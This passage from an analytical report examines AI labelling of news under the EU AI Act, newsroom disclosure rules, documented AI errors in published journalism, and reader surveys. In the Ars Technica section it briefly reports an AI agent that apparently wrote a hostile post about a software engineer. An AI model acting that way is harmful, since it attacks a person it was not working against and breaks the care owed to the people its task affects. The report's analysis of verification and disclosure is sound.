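| Cleveland.com | February–March 2026 | AI drafting, at least where the reporter did little | Yes | Shared byline and a note at the foot |
| New York Times | May 2026, freelancers only | None needed, because of the ban | No | Not applicable |
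| PA Media | March 2026 | None needed, because of the ban | No | Not applicable |
| Asahi Shimbun | November 2026 | Generation plays a large part | Apparently | An explanation to readers |

None of these triggers matches the AI Act's, which is the absence of human review. Nearly all the outlets that let AI write already require a person to check the result, so the Act's trigger would rarely apply to them. When they disclose, they do so because of how much AI contributed, which means they treat the notice as information about the text's origin.

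### The swimming pool article under three tests

Suppose a reporter spends three and a half hours covering the council's vote on the swimming pool, including attending the meeting, making some phone calls and typing up the notes. A language model turns the notes into a 400-word draft within seconds. An editor then spends half an hour checking the draft against the minutes and rewriting 100 words. In a second case, the reporter skips the meeting and only forwards the minutes to the model, and the editor does the same work.

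| Test | Drafted from the reporter's notes | Drafted from forwarded minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI | Notice | Notice |
| "Primarily or solely done by AI" (Reuters) | Depends what counts | Notice |
| The reporter did minimal work (Cleveland.com's byline rule) | No notice | Shared byline |

Reuters' test is the hard one to apply, because a conscientious editor could answer it either way, depending on whether it is about writing the text or producing the story. The model wrote 300 of the 400 words, so AI primarily did the writing. But people chose all the facts and did virtually all of the four hours' work, so AI plainly did not produce the story.

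Cleveland.com's rule depends on the reporter's effort, so the first version needs no notice even though the model wrote most of it. This is fair to the reporter, whose three and a half hours deserve credit, but it misleads readers about who wrote the sentences. The any-use test avoids that, but it would also require a notice if the reporter had written every word and used AI only to transcribe the phone calls, and readers couldn't tell the two cases apart from the notice alone.

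A European newspaper would not have to label either version, because the editor checked the substance of both. The EU's test is the easiest to apply here because the editor knows whether the check took place. It is also the only test under which the second version would carry no notice or shared byline.

### Who can hold a newsroom to its own rule

All these outlets wrote their own rules and can rewrite them. Press councils, the industry's self-regulatory bodies, are the obvious candidates to enforce a common standard, but their guidance on AI may not be binding. The South African Press Council's *Guidance note on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) doesn't extend the country's press code, and "No complaint may be lodged" under it. A reader could presumably still complain about accuracy if a member paper got the pool vote wrong. But if the article was correct and the paper hid that AI wrote it,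 the reader would have to find a breach of the ordinary code. That is close to the result under the EU exemption. A council that wanted to enforce disclosure would have to put it in its binding code.

Union contracts have been more forceful. The main example is the first union contract for journalists at Politico, an American political news outlet owned by Axel Springer, the German group that also owns Business Insider. The 2024 contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect people's jobs. Any AI used in newsgathering must meet Politico's own ethical standards and include human oversight.

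Politico then launched two AI products without the notice. Live Summaries covered the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the homepage, with no human editing. Report-Builder wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations of the journalists' articles. The union complained in August 2024, and on 26 November 2025 an arbitrator found that both products had breached the contract. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the summaries contained factual errors that nobody corrected. The arbitrator wrote that AI, as used in these two cases, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". NewsGuild's *VICTORY* reported that after months of negotiation, Politico agreed to withdraw Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries. This is the union's account. The ruling concerned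 two unedited products, not AI drafts that an editor has checked.

The contract required oversight for both products, and a label could not have replaced it. The AI Act would have treated them differently. Live Summaries were public-interest text that nobody had reviewed, so today Politico could lawfully publish them in Europe with an "AI" label at the top, even with mistakes in them. Report-Builder's reports might not need a label, because if each went only to the subscriber who ordered it, Politico didn't publish it in the Commission's sense.

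But the contract protected the staff. Readers who relied on a wrong summary couldn't have brought the case, and the staff waited 15 months for the ruling. A newsroom with no union, or one whose union didn't bargain over AI, has no such protection. Politico's ethical standards became enforceable because the contract referred to them, but most newsrooms' AI policies are not part of any contract.

### Grades of AI involvement

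Several proposals would replace the yes-or-no label with labels that show how much AI was used. The Asahi Shimbun's three categories could become three labels, and the EU's icon already comes with either "generated" or "modified". Such a scale would solve the pool article's problem, since the newspaper could say that AI drafted the article without implying that nobody reported it. It would also distinguish a newspaper that used AI to tidy its grammar from one that used it to write everything, which a single label does not.

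Borchardt (2024) interviewed Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute for *Transparency is important, but the public does not want AI labels everywhere*. Newman considers transparency important but thinks people want a label only where AI is "materially important". Graded disclosure allows a newspaper to leave the lowest level of AI use unlabelled and draw readers' attention to the higher levels.

A scale that measures how much of the text AI wrote can give a lower grade to an article that is more exposed to AI errors. Suppose a council's minutes run to 40 pages. One reporter has AI condense them to ten points and writes an article from those points. Another reads all 40 pages, picks the facts and has AI write the article. If the ten points leave out that a vote was provisional, the first article will be wrong, but it will carry a lower grade than the second, or no label at all, because AI wrote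 none of its text.

Schell's "agency matrix" covers decision-making authority as well as authorship. That handles the 40 pages better, because AI decided which facts the first reporter saw. The form is also harder to fill in, because somebody has to reconstruct who decided what. That is usually the reporter, who may not remember and has some reason to pick the lower grade. Two newsrooms could easily grade the same article differently.

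Grades also don't show whether anyone checked the text. An article marked "generated" might be the most or least carefully checked in the paper.

### Details behind an icon

Disclosure can also be layered, with a short label on the page and an explanation one click away. The EU's Code encourages this but doesn't require it, and the BBC's guidance suggests explaining how and why AI was used, as well as disclosing that it was. Layering can convey more than a scale of grades. Readers who don't care see only a two-letter label, while those who do can find out that a model drafted the pool article from a reporter's notes and that an editor checked it against the minutes.

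In *How Transparent Should I Be About AI?*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in July 2026, the technology ethics columnist Anika Collier Navaroli listed every use of AI behind the column. A Google AI answer had confirmed something Navaroli half remembered, but Google's Gemini could find no source for it, and Navaroli cut the claim. Autocomplete had supplied the spelling of "chagrin", and ChatGPT had suggested other words for "small group". Readers learn something about how Navaroli works from the cut claim, but almost nothing from the spelling of "chagrin". If a newspaper listed both kinds of detail for every article, readers would have trouble finding the useful ones.

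The details also take time to write. If a paper publishes 150 articles a day and each explanation takes four minutes, the explanations take ten hours of work a day, more than one full-time job. Software could fill in much of each explanation from a log like the one Reuters planned, but only if journalists keep the log complete and accurate. A standard sentence, such as Cleveland.com's note, is easier. The note tells readers that AI helped and staff reviewed the article, but not whether AI wrote all of it or one paragraph.

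Syndication makes the problem worse, because an agency's customers may print the article without the link to its explanation, as they could with AP's earnings stories. Even when the link is there, the explanation corrects a misleading label only for readers who click. For example, "AI" in capitals might make people think that nobody reported the pool story, and those who don't click would not see the correction.

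### One statement for the whole outlet

The easiest option is a single public page on how the newsroom uses AI. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) is a ready-made text for small outlets. It makes journalists responsible for everything the outlet publishes and covers the outlet's reasons for using AI. favs.news' *AI Policy* adopts much of it word for word and lists the tasks AI helps with, such as summarising articles, tightening language and transcribing interviews. It adds that readers will be told "how and why" if AI plays "a major role" in a story.

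A published AI policy page can cover uses too minor to mention on every article. It also avoids making any one article look suspect, which is publishers' main objection to labels, and readers and staff can quote it when the paper falls short. A small newsroom can publish one in an afternoon.

The page is nearly useless to someone reading a particular article. If AI wrote 9 in every 100 articles, about the share that detection software flagged in American newspapers, a reader who sees that the paper "sometimes" uses AI knows at most that any given article has a 9 percent chance of being AI-written. The wording can also promise very little. In Poynter's template, the outlet will "strive to verify anything created with generative AI". That is an honest promise for a newsroom of three people, but the EU exemption requires that every unlabelled text has actually been reviewed. The template's next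 sentence allows for unreviewed output, such as a chatbot's answers, provided that safeguards exist. The version at favs.news omits that sentence.

A European paper can't replace a required label with a general statement, because readers must see the label when they first encounter the text. When the exemption applies, no label is required, and the paper can still tell readers once that AI drafts some of its articles and that editors check each of them. Cleveland.com does something similar less formally, as Quinn has written to readers at length about the rewrite desk. A general statement would partly answer the objection that the exemption lets papers hide their use of AI, but it wouldn't help readers who want to know whether AI drafted a particular article.

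### Nutrition labels

The last of these proposals, inspired by food packaging, comes from the British thinktank the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR). Its January 2026 report on the growing use of AI as a source of news, *AI's got news for you* (Powell and Jung, 2026), reports that 24 percent of people use AI to look for information every week. IPPR wants "nutrition labels" in a standard format, so that people can see "where AI answers come from and how they're shaped" (IPPR, *Revealed*). The labels would go on answers from AI companies' products, not on newspaper articles. *Revealed* also calls for AI companies to pay for the news they use, and for public money to back a BBC-led AI news service.

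The proposal is strongest where Article 50(4) doesn't apply. A chatbot's answer about the swimming pool needs no visible label under that clause, and no editor has checked it. But AI companies still make choices about sources that an editor would otherwise make, and IPPR found that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC. A reader who saw that on a label could look elsewhere. A standard format would also let the reader compare products.

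The comparison with food labels holds for the list of sources but not for much else. Two laboratories measuring the sugar in a cereal will get about the same figure. Nobody can measure "how an answer was shaped" in that way, because the answer depends on the model's training as well as on the articles it used. An accurate list of sources also doesn't guarantee an accurate answer, since an answer can cite the BBC and misreport it.

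Newspapers could borrow the format. A label on the pool article might have one line for its sources (the minutes and two interviews), one for AI's part (the first draft) and one for the check (by the news editor, against the minutes). Those three lines would tell readers more than any of the other labels. An outsider could test the first line by asking the council for the minutes and ringing the two people the reporter interviewed, but would have to take the newspaper's word for the check.

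## Whether editors catch the errors

A label naming the editor who checked the pool article would help readers only if such checks find mistakes. The exemption depends on this even more, because it removes the label when an editor has checked the text. Since late 2022, newsrooms have published enough faulty AI text to show how checking fails, and most of them later explained what happened. It is much harder to tell from their explanations how often checking fails, which a lawmaker would want to know.

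### CNET's 77 explainers

In November 2022 CNET, an American technology site, began using its own AI engine to draft short explainers on personal finance. By the following January it had published 77, about 1 percent of its output in that period. Editors outlined each story, then expanded and edited the AI's draft. According to The Shortcut's *CNET's AI writer can't do basic math*, editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo said that "an editor with topical expertise" had reviewed, fact-checked and edited every story. As described, this process meets the Guidelines' definition of human review.

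One explainer suggested that a saver who put $10,000 into an account paying 3 percent a year would earn $10,300 after twelve months, according to the correction that B&T reprinted. The saver would earn $300, and $10,300 would be the balance at the end of the year. Because the figure is part of the calculation, an editor skimming the sentence would recognise it. To catch the mistake, the editor had to stop at the word "earn" and ask whether the figure was the interest or the total.

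Futurism, another technology site, found the error that CNET's editors had missed, and CNET then audited all 77 of its AI-written stories. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports corrections on 41 of them, or 53 percent. CNET said only a small number needed substantial correction, and the others had faults such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers and vague wording. In a handful of stories, sentences closely resembled text published elsewhere, because an editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed them.

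At first, readers could find out that AI had helped only by hovering over the byline. CNET later moved the notice into plain view and changed the byline to "CNET Money". A European publisher working the same way today could probably omit the notice. The Guidelines define review by what the reviewer does, and a person can check a text in good faith and still miss things, as CNET suggested when it told Vice that "humans make mistakes, too". An audit with 41 corrections would therefore not necessarily prove that the fact-check was cursory, though an authority might argue that it does.

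The engine was a 2022 system, and current models rarely miscalculate interest on a savings account, so the episode is weak evidence about the errors models make now. But it is fairly good evidence about editors, because they knew the subject, knew that software had written the drafts, and had only 77 short pieces to check.

### Sports scores and imaginary novels

In other cases, it is doubtful that anyone read the text. In August 2023 the Columbus Dispatch and other Gannett papers published dozens of high-school sports reports from a service called LedeAI. One report had unfilled placeholders where the team mascots should have been. Readers mocked the stories on social media, and Gannett paused the service in all its markets. The Dispatch's principles required staff to verify AI content, but a Gannett spokesperson did not answer when Axios asked whether anyone had reviewed the stories before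 publication (*Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program*, 2023). According to KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*, several corrected stories carried a note describing them as "AI-generated" and attributing the problems to "errors in coding, programming or style".

LedeAI was a template system, so the EU rule probably would not have applied to it. Its co-founder, Jay Allred, told On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle* that people had written every word in its database and that others had checked them. The placeholders came from bugs in code written for Gannett. A person wrote the most ridiculed phrase, "close encounter of the athletic kind". The programme's host found it or a similar phrase in more than 140 articles that Allred's own newsroom had published that year.

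In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times published a 64-page summer supplement, "Heat Index", that recommended 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. It credited the novelist Isabel Allende, for example, with an imaginary climate novel, *Tidewater*. The freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted that he had used AI and had not checked what it produced. *Sun-Times in AI flap* (Miller, 2025) reproduces a statement in which the newspaper called the inaccuracies unacceptable and said it was "equally unacceptable" that readers could not tell that an outside company had produced the section. The newspaper did not charge subscribers for that edition.

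That company was King Features, part of the magazine publisher Hearst. Victor Lim, a vice-president at the newspaper's owner, told 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the section and that they had assumed the supplier edited it (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). King Features said it had fired Buscaglia, according to Fortune (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), which printed the same section, reported that Buscaglia had put it together in February. The companies therefore had about three months to look up 15 titles, which takes perhaps a quarter of an hour.

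The Inquirer ran the section on Thursday 15 May and the Sun-Times on Sunday the 18th. A book podcaster raised the alarm on the social network Threads, and by Tuesday the story was national news. In *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, Belshaw quotes at length an apology by Melissa Bell, who runs the Sun-Times's parent company. Bell wrote that AI had played a part, but that people had submitted the stories and printed them.

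A list like this needs a label under Article 50(4), assuming new books count as a cultural development of public interest. But King Features said the freelancer, Buscaglia, had not told it he used AI, so neither the syndicate nor the newspapers knew that the list might need a label. The duty to label it would probably have fallen on Buscaglia, because he decided to use the software. If an editor at either newspaper had checked the titles, the list would not have run.

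### Bloomberg's 99 percent

The financial news company Bloomberg added AI-generated summaries to its articles in early 2025. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to a New York Times report excerpted by Price (2025). The Washington Times (2025) gives three examples. One summary wrongly stated that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans. Bloomberg withdrew another, on tariffs, for an unspecified "inaccuracy" and a third because it did not attribute a claim about when tariffs would begin.

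Siegler quotes Bloomberg's reply that it publishes thousands of articles a day, that "currently 99 percent of A.I. summaries meet our editorial standards", and that it is open with readers about corrections and its use of AI. Bloomberg also says its journalists have full control over whether a summary appears. They can therefore block or remove summaries, but this leaves open whether anyone compared each one with its article before it appeared. Under the Guidelines, having that power without using it would not be enough, and Bloomberg would have to label the summaries nobody had checked, which it says it did anyway.

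Bloomberg's 99 percent figure is one of the few rates any outlet has offered, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. If only 1,000 articles a day carried a summary, 1 percent would be ten substandard summaries a day, or about 880 between New Year and 29 March. Bloomberg had corrected about 36 by then. Perhaps far fewer articles had summaries, or its journalists blocked most of the bad ones before publication, or most of the bad ones stayed up. The figure doesn't show which explanation is right, and the last would be a serious failing.

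### Quotations that nobody said

One of the errors that drew most attention in 2026 appeared in Ars Technica, a technology site owned by Condé Nast. On 13 February it published an article about an AI agent that had apparently written a hostile post about a software engineer, Scott Shambaugh. The article quoted Shambaugh saying things he had never said. He pointed this out, and two days later the site retracted the article. In its *Editor's Note* (2026), the site blamed "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and called the case a serious failure of standards. The editors had reviewed recent work and found no further cases.

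Ars Technica's policy required a clear label on AI-generated material, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. The article had no such label, presumably because only the reporter knew that AI had been involved. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed the reporter's dismissal. Ars Technica did not specify what an editor had done with the article before publication. An ordinary edit would not have caught the problem, because nothing in the text shows that a quotation is made up. An editor would have had to compare it with Shambaugh's real words or ask him.

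*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases, records a similar mistake by the New York Times a few months later. The newspaper published an AI summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. The summary may well have been fair, which would make the error harder to spot, since an editor who knows Canadian politics would find nothing odd in it.

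Extensive editing can still miss errors. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, yet Rosenbaum (2026) admits in *I wrote The Future of Truth* that it still contained 26 quotations that did not hold up. A log of the changes would have looked impeccable, but the editors were evidently working on the prose. The Guidelines recognize this difference by requiring a check of substance. In practice, though, both kinds of work are done on the same screen, often by the same person, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

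Close reading does not reveal who wrote a text. The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit outlet, published an AI-written column under the name of a nonexistent author. According to Tobitt, it suspected nothing until an invoice arrived in a different name. Wired had caught a fake freelancer in the same way the year before.

### Fifty stories a day

The failures in autumn 2026 were more about quantity. Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that one person was producing more than 50 stories a day for Quartz, a business news site, apparently with heavy use of AI. At 50 stories, an eight-hour day without a break allows 9 minutes and 36 seconds to choose each subject, run the software, read the result and publish it. If each check took half an hour, as assumed earlier for the pool article, 50 checks would take 25 hours.

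One person probably could not compare 50 stories with their sources every day, although a short rewrite of a company announcement can be checked quickly and the volume alone does not prove that there were errors. To use the exemption for readers in Europe, Quartz's owners would have to argue that one person's review was real engagement with the substance, or that somebody else was doing the checking.

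The Daily Beast, an American political tabloid, had guardrails when it experimented with AI for its "cheats", 150-word summaries of the news, but an error still got through (Arana 2026, *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*). In October, Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI* reported that the Washington Sun had taken down or changed several articles and replaced at least one entirely with an editor's note.

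A recent case at the Sacramento Bee is awkward for defenders of the exemption. Columbia Journalism Review found that the newspaper had removed a line from an article made with its parent company's AI tool after someone noticed an error, and had printed no correction. Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, replied that the paper's journalists had reviewed the article and "confirmed it was factual". He said an editor had changed it only because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. If the magazine is right, the review missed a mistake, and readers of the edited version have no way to know. Other articles made with the tool had mixed up the days of the week.

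The table sorts the main cases by whether someone checked the text and whether readers were told about the AI. All the outlets are American and most of the cases predate the EU rule, so the last column is hypothetical.

| Case | Did a person review the text? | Did readers get a notice? | Who noticed the error | Would the exemption have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNET, 2022–23 | Yes, according to CNET | Yes, but at first only on hovering | Futurism | Probably |
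| Sacramento Bee, 2026 | Yes, according to McClatchy | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| Bloomberg, 2025 | Journalists could block summaries; unclear whether they read each one | Yes, according to Bloomberg | Unclear | Only for summaries that someone checked |
| Ars Technica, 2026 | Unclear | No | The man misquoted | Only if an editor had checked the facts |
| Gannett, 2023 | Gannett did not answer | The correction notes mentioned AI | Readers | Probably not needed, since LedeAI used templates |
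| Chicago Sun-Times, 2025 | Not at the newspaper | No | A book podcaster | No |

The exemption would probably have applied only in the two cases where the publisher firmly claims a review. It would not have covered the Sun-Times list, which nobody at the newspaper had read, so the list would have needed a disclosure. CNET could probably have published its explainer on compound interest without one.

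### Why scandals give no error rate

Such a list can't show that editors are bad at catching AI errors, because it leaves out the errors they catch before publication. Even if editors caught 999 of every 1,000 errors, only the remaining one could become a case.

Nor does anyone know how many AI-written articles the list of known cases should be compared with. In one sample of 186,000 American newspaper articles, detection software flagged 9 percent, or almost 17,000. The known cases number a few dozen across four years and several countries, so either AI text in newspapers is mostly sound or most of its errors go unnoticed.

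The errors that come to light are also unusual because they are easy to check. A reader can look up a novel attributed to Isabel Allende and find that it doesn't exist, and an engineer can recognise a quote he never gave. If a model wrote that a council had spent €1.2 million on a pool when the minutes had €2.1 million, perhaps five readers in the town could tell, and they might not write in. Lists of cases also mix factual errors with breaches of policy. Tobitt's list includes the Australian site Crikey, which withdrew several pieces whose author had edited them with ChatGPT. That broke the site's AI policy whether or not the pieces contained errors.

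Published corrections greatly undercount errors, even in ordinary journalism. *Setting the Record Straight* (2007), Scott Maier's study of ten newspapers, found that fewer than 2 percent of stories with factual errors were ever corrected. If that ratio held for AI text, each published correction would represent more than 50 flawed articles. It may not hold, because critics read AI articles with unusual suspicion. CNET's audit partly avoids this problem because someone rechecked every story, and it is the only one of these cases that gives a proper error rate. But it covers one small project in one newsroom, using software that is now four years old.

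### What people do with a confident machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events the computer failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

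An editor who has the council minutes open while reviewing an AI draft is in a rather similar position, since the minutes are the reliable instrument and the draft is the aid. The editor can miss what the draft leaves out, such as the fact that a vote was provisional, or accept what it gets wrong.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 management consultants. Some of them worked on a business problem that the researchers chose because the AI tended to get it wrong, although the right answer was in the material the consultants had. Those who used the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach that answer than those who worked alone, even though they were well paid and had an incentive to do well. The model, GPT-4, is long out of date, but the result concerns how people behave when the AI is wrong.

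People may check AI's work less carefully when the AI is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with the help of AI of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those who had a weaker AI and knew to check it.

The newest research suggests the same. For a 2026 working paper, summarised in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school ran three studies with 1,372 participants. People adopted AI answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong, and their confidence still rose. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" and think it is most likely when the output arrives fluently, confidently or "with minimal friction", as a finished 400-word draft generally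 does.

None of these participants were editors, whose job is to doubt other people's copy. Nor did the experiments test the task that matters most for the exemption, checking a news article against its sources on a deadline. Still, the consultants' result is hard to dismiss, because analysis is also part of their job.

The consequences for a newspaper depend on two numbers. Let *p* be the share of AI drafts with a serious error and *c* the share of those errors that the editor catches. The share of published articles with an error is then *p* × (1 − *c*). With invented figures:

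| Drafts with a serious error (*p*) | Errors the editor catches (*c*) | Published articles with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 2% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 4% | 90% | 0.4% |
| 4% | 50% | 2% |

The first and last rows come out the same. A model that makes a fifth as many mistakes brings readers no benefit if editors come to trust it and go from catching nine errors in ten to catching half. This is the strongest reason to doubt that better models alone will settle the question. But if *p* gets close enough to zero, *c* stops mattering.

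The closest thing to a large measurement of *p* in news is an October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers that AI assistants had given to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and a major accuracy problem in 20 percent. But those answers came from chatbots searching the web, and turning one set of minutes into an article is easier. The assistants have also improved a good deal since. The 20 percent figure is therefore probably too high for a newsroom's drafts today and is not suitable as the value of *p* in the formula.

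### How accurate is the news people write?

AI text checked by an editor should be compared with news written by a reporter and checked by an editor, which is much less accurate than most readers assume. In *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Maier surveyed 4,800 people who had been sources for stories in 14 American newspapers about errors in those stories. The sources found errors in 61 percent of the local news and feature stories, one of the highest rates in about seventy years of such research.

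CNET's 53 percent is lower than that, but the two figures measure different things. Maier's sources could object to anything, including a misleading emphasis or a quotation out of context, and some were surely just annoyed at how they came across. CNET counted only the faults it chose to correct. Its explainers should also have contained far fewer errors than a local news story, because they covered matters such as how compound interest works, which any textbook gets right. A reporter covering a dispute between neighbours has to establish facts that nobody has written down.

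Maier's figure weakens one common argument against the exemption, that AI-written text should be labelled until editors can guarantee its accuracy. Editors have never guaranteed the accuracy of reporters' stories either, and those carry no warning even though sources would dispute something in six in ten of them. It would be fairer to require that edited AI text be no less accurate than edited human text. Showing this would take a study of both in the same newsrooms, using the same method, with sources rather than publishers judging accuracy.

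Such a comparison would also have to consider the kind of error. A reporter who mishears a name usually gets the rest of the meeting right because she was there, whereas a model that invents a witness may also invent a plausible age, job and opinion. An editor can also ask a reporter where a figure came from and hear the hesitation in the answer, but a model may answer the same question fluently even if it made the figure up.

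### Tired editors

The editors responsible for this checking are already complaining about it. Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries for the Reuters Institute in 2026. Nearly every newsroom she spoke to still regarded human oversight as the main safeguard for AI-generated content, but she found that oversight was under strain in many of them.

Sannuta Raghu, who heads AI product work at the Indian news site Scroll, said her staff now go "with this fine-tooth comb" over text they would once have been comfortable publishing, "and so that is causing fatigue". Scroll has responded by limiting how much AI-assisted output it expects staff to review. It took up AI to produce more, but has found that its output is limited by how much staff can check. By Waugh's account, Quartz seems to have no such limit.

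In many newsrooms, the work falls to middle managers. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, called that level "super packed" and disliked having to ask its editors to take on AI governance as well. In a survey of 448 newsrooms by the consultancy FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, which Sharma cites, efficiency was the most common measure of success with AI, and 42 percent reported saving time. Managers who have to show time saved will probably be reluctant to add half an hour of checking to each article.

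Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI at Czech Television and took part in the working groups on the EU's Code, doubts the exemption itself. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," she told Sharma, referring to the links an AI tool gives to show where a claim came from. From there, she said, it is a small step to an almost finished article. Her worry applies even to diligent, honest editors, because the draft reads well, the sources are already one click away, and other drafts are waiting.

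These are interviews, and people who run AI programmes may notice the trouble more than others do. None of the interviewees measured how many errors the tired editors missed. But they describe first-hand the newsroom conditions that the experiments suggest would make checking worse.

### Checks that might work

Defenders of review can answer that the errors above got through because nobody reviewed the text properly. Nobody at the Sun-Times opened the supplement, and nobody compared the quotations attributed to Shambaugh with his actual words. On this view, newsrooms should check properly, and those that do should keep the exemption. The reply is fair for most of the cases in the table, but not for CNET, unless one decides after the fact that its editors weren't really checking.

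At Cleveland.com, where an AI rewrite desk turns reporters' notes into articles, the reporter Hannah Drown told Columbia Journalism Review that the arrangement works well "as long as we do our due diligence" and she supplies correct information. The paper's editors say it gives her time to visit farmers and residents worried about losing their land. Unlike CNET's editors, Drown gathered the facts in the draft herself, so she is likely to notice if the model puts a farm in the wrong county.

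That suggests that the person who did the reporting should check the draft, and somebody else should edit it afterwards. This works only where there was reporting, because when an article is made from a press release or a rival's story, nobody in the newsroom has first-hand knowledge to check it against. Drown's account also comes from a single satisfied reporter, and Cleveland.com has not published an error count alongside it.

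Other newsrooms are trying to rely less on one person's review. Scroll's limit on volume is one way to do this. Factchequeado, which checks facts for Spanish speakers in the United States, has its chatbot tested automatically at regular intervals and adds its own evaluation every two weeks. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, wants people to review the whole output as well as single texts, since some faults show up only as patterns. The BBC's James Fletcher told Sharma, for example, that people can see whether translation software defaults to male pronouns by looking at 10,000 articles, but not by looking at one. Raghu is also developing a format, the "News Atom", that attaches the source and context to each sentence, which should make claims quicker to check because editors won't have to search for their origin.

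*Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI systems to research, write and fact-check. Review by software does not qualify for the exemption under the Guidelines, so the Croatian and Italian publishers would also need a human reviewer or a label. This rule may soon seem outdated, because comparing 400 words with 40 pages of minutes is tedious for people and easy for current models. But the checking model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the article, and it can't ring the council. A sensible newsroom would use both, with the software marking every claim it cannot find in the source and the editor checking those claims. The Guidelines do not specify whether an editor who reads only the marked claims has deliberately examined the text.

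A newsroom could also test its checking by planting errors. Suppose it slips 50 into AI drafts over a month without telling the editors which drafts, and they catch 40, a rate of about 80 percent. If they also caught 120 real errors that month, there were probably about 150 in total, and some 30 reached readers. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so the newsroom has to design them carefully. Before the articles go online, it also has to remove the ten planted errors that the editors missed.

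## What a label does to readers

Readers of the pool article can't see whether the editor checked the minutes, so much of the dispute over the exemption is about how people react when an article mentions AI and when it doesn't. Publishers expect a label to make readers doubt sound articles, while supporters of labels point out that people want them. In surveys and experiments that have tested parts of both claims, most people ask for labels but tend to think a little less of the articles that carry one.

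### What people tell survey researchers

The Reuters Institute has surveyed the public about AI in news every year since 2024. For the latest survey, the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of nine countries between 14 August and 28 September 2026, just after the EU rule took effect. In *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026) found that 12 percent of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 19 percent with AI news under human oversight, and 67 percent with news made by people.

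The most relevant figure for the exemption is the 19 percent who are comfortable with AI-made news under human oversight. Out of 100 people, roughly 12 accept news made without any human involvement, and oversight persuades another seven. A further 48 are comfortable only when people make the news. If most readers thought an editor's check was enough, the 19 percent would be much closer to the share comfortable with news made by people, so the survey supports the case for labelling edited text.

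The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* is weaker evidence for labelling than its numbers suggest. It asked about news made "mostly by AI with some human oversight", which could mean an editor glancing at the headline, whereas the exemption requires at least a fact-check or real editorial control. Discomfort with such news also doesn't necessarily mean wanting a label, since some of the 81 percent who were uncomfortable might simply prefer that newspapers stop making it.

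People's comfort with AI also varies by task, but the EU exemption treats a reviewed translation and a reviewed AI draft alike. In a 2025 survey question that specified some human oversight for every task, 55 percent were comfortable with AI correcting an article's spelling and grammar and 53 percent with AI translating it, but only 33 percent with AI writing the text and 30 percent with AI rewriting an article for different audiences.

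Only 33 percent of respondents thought that human editors always or often check AI output before publishing it. The figure was 25 percent in Britain and 44 percent in Argentina. It was 57 percent among people who strongly trust the news and 19 percent among those who strongly distrust it. Few respondents have seen a newsroom at work, so the Reuters Institute interprets the low overall figure partly as cynicism about the media. Still, the exemption relies on a check that readers can't see and that most don't take for granted.

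Surveys that ask directly about disclosure get much more lopsided answers. In July and August 2024, Trusting News, an American project that advises newsrooms on how to earn trust, collected more than 6,000 responses through ten news organisations, including AP. According to The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters, 94 percent wanted newsrooms to disclose AI use, 87 percent wanted to know why it was used, and 92 percent wanted to know that a human had helped vet the information. The respondents chose to answer a survey about journalism, often through a box on a news site, so the figures for the public are probably lower.

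The 92 percent figure doesn't fully support either side. Defenders of the exemption can say that readers care about human review, which is what the law requires. But the readers wanted to be told about the review, and a publisher that uses the exemption doesn't have to disclose either the review or the use of AI.

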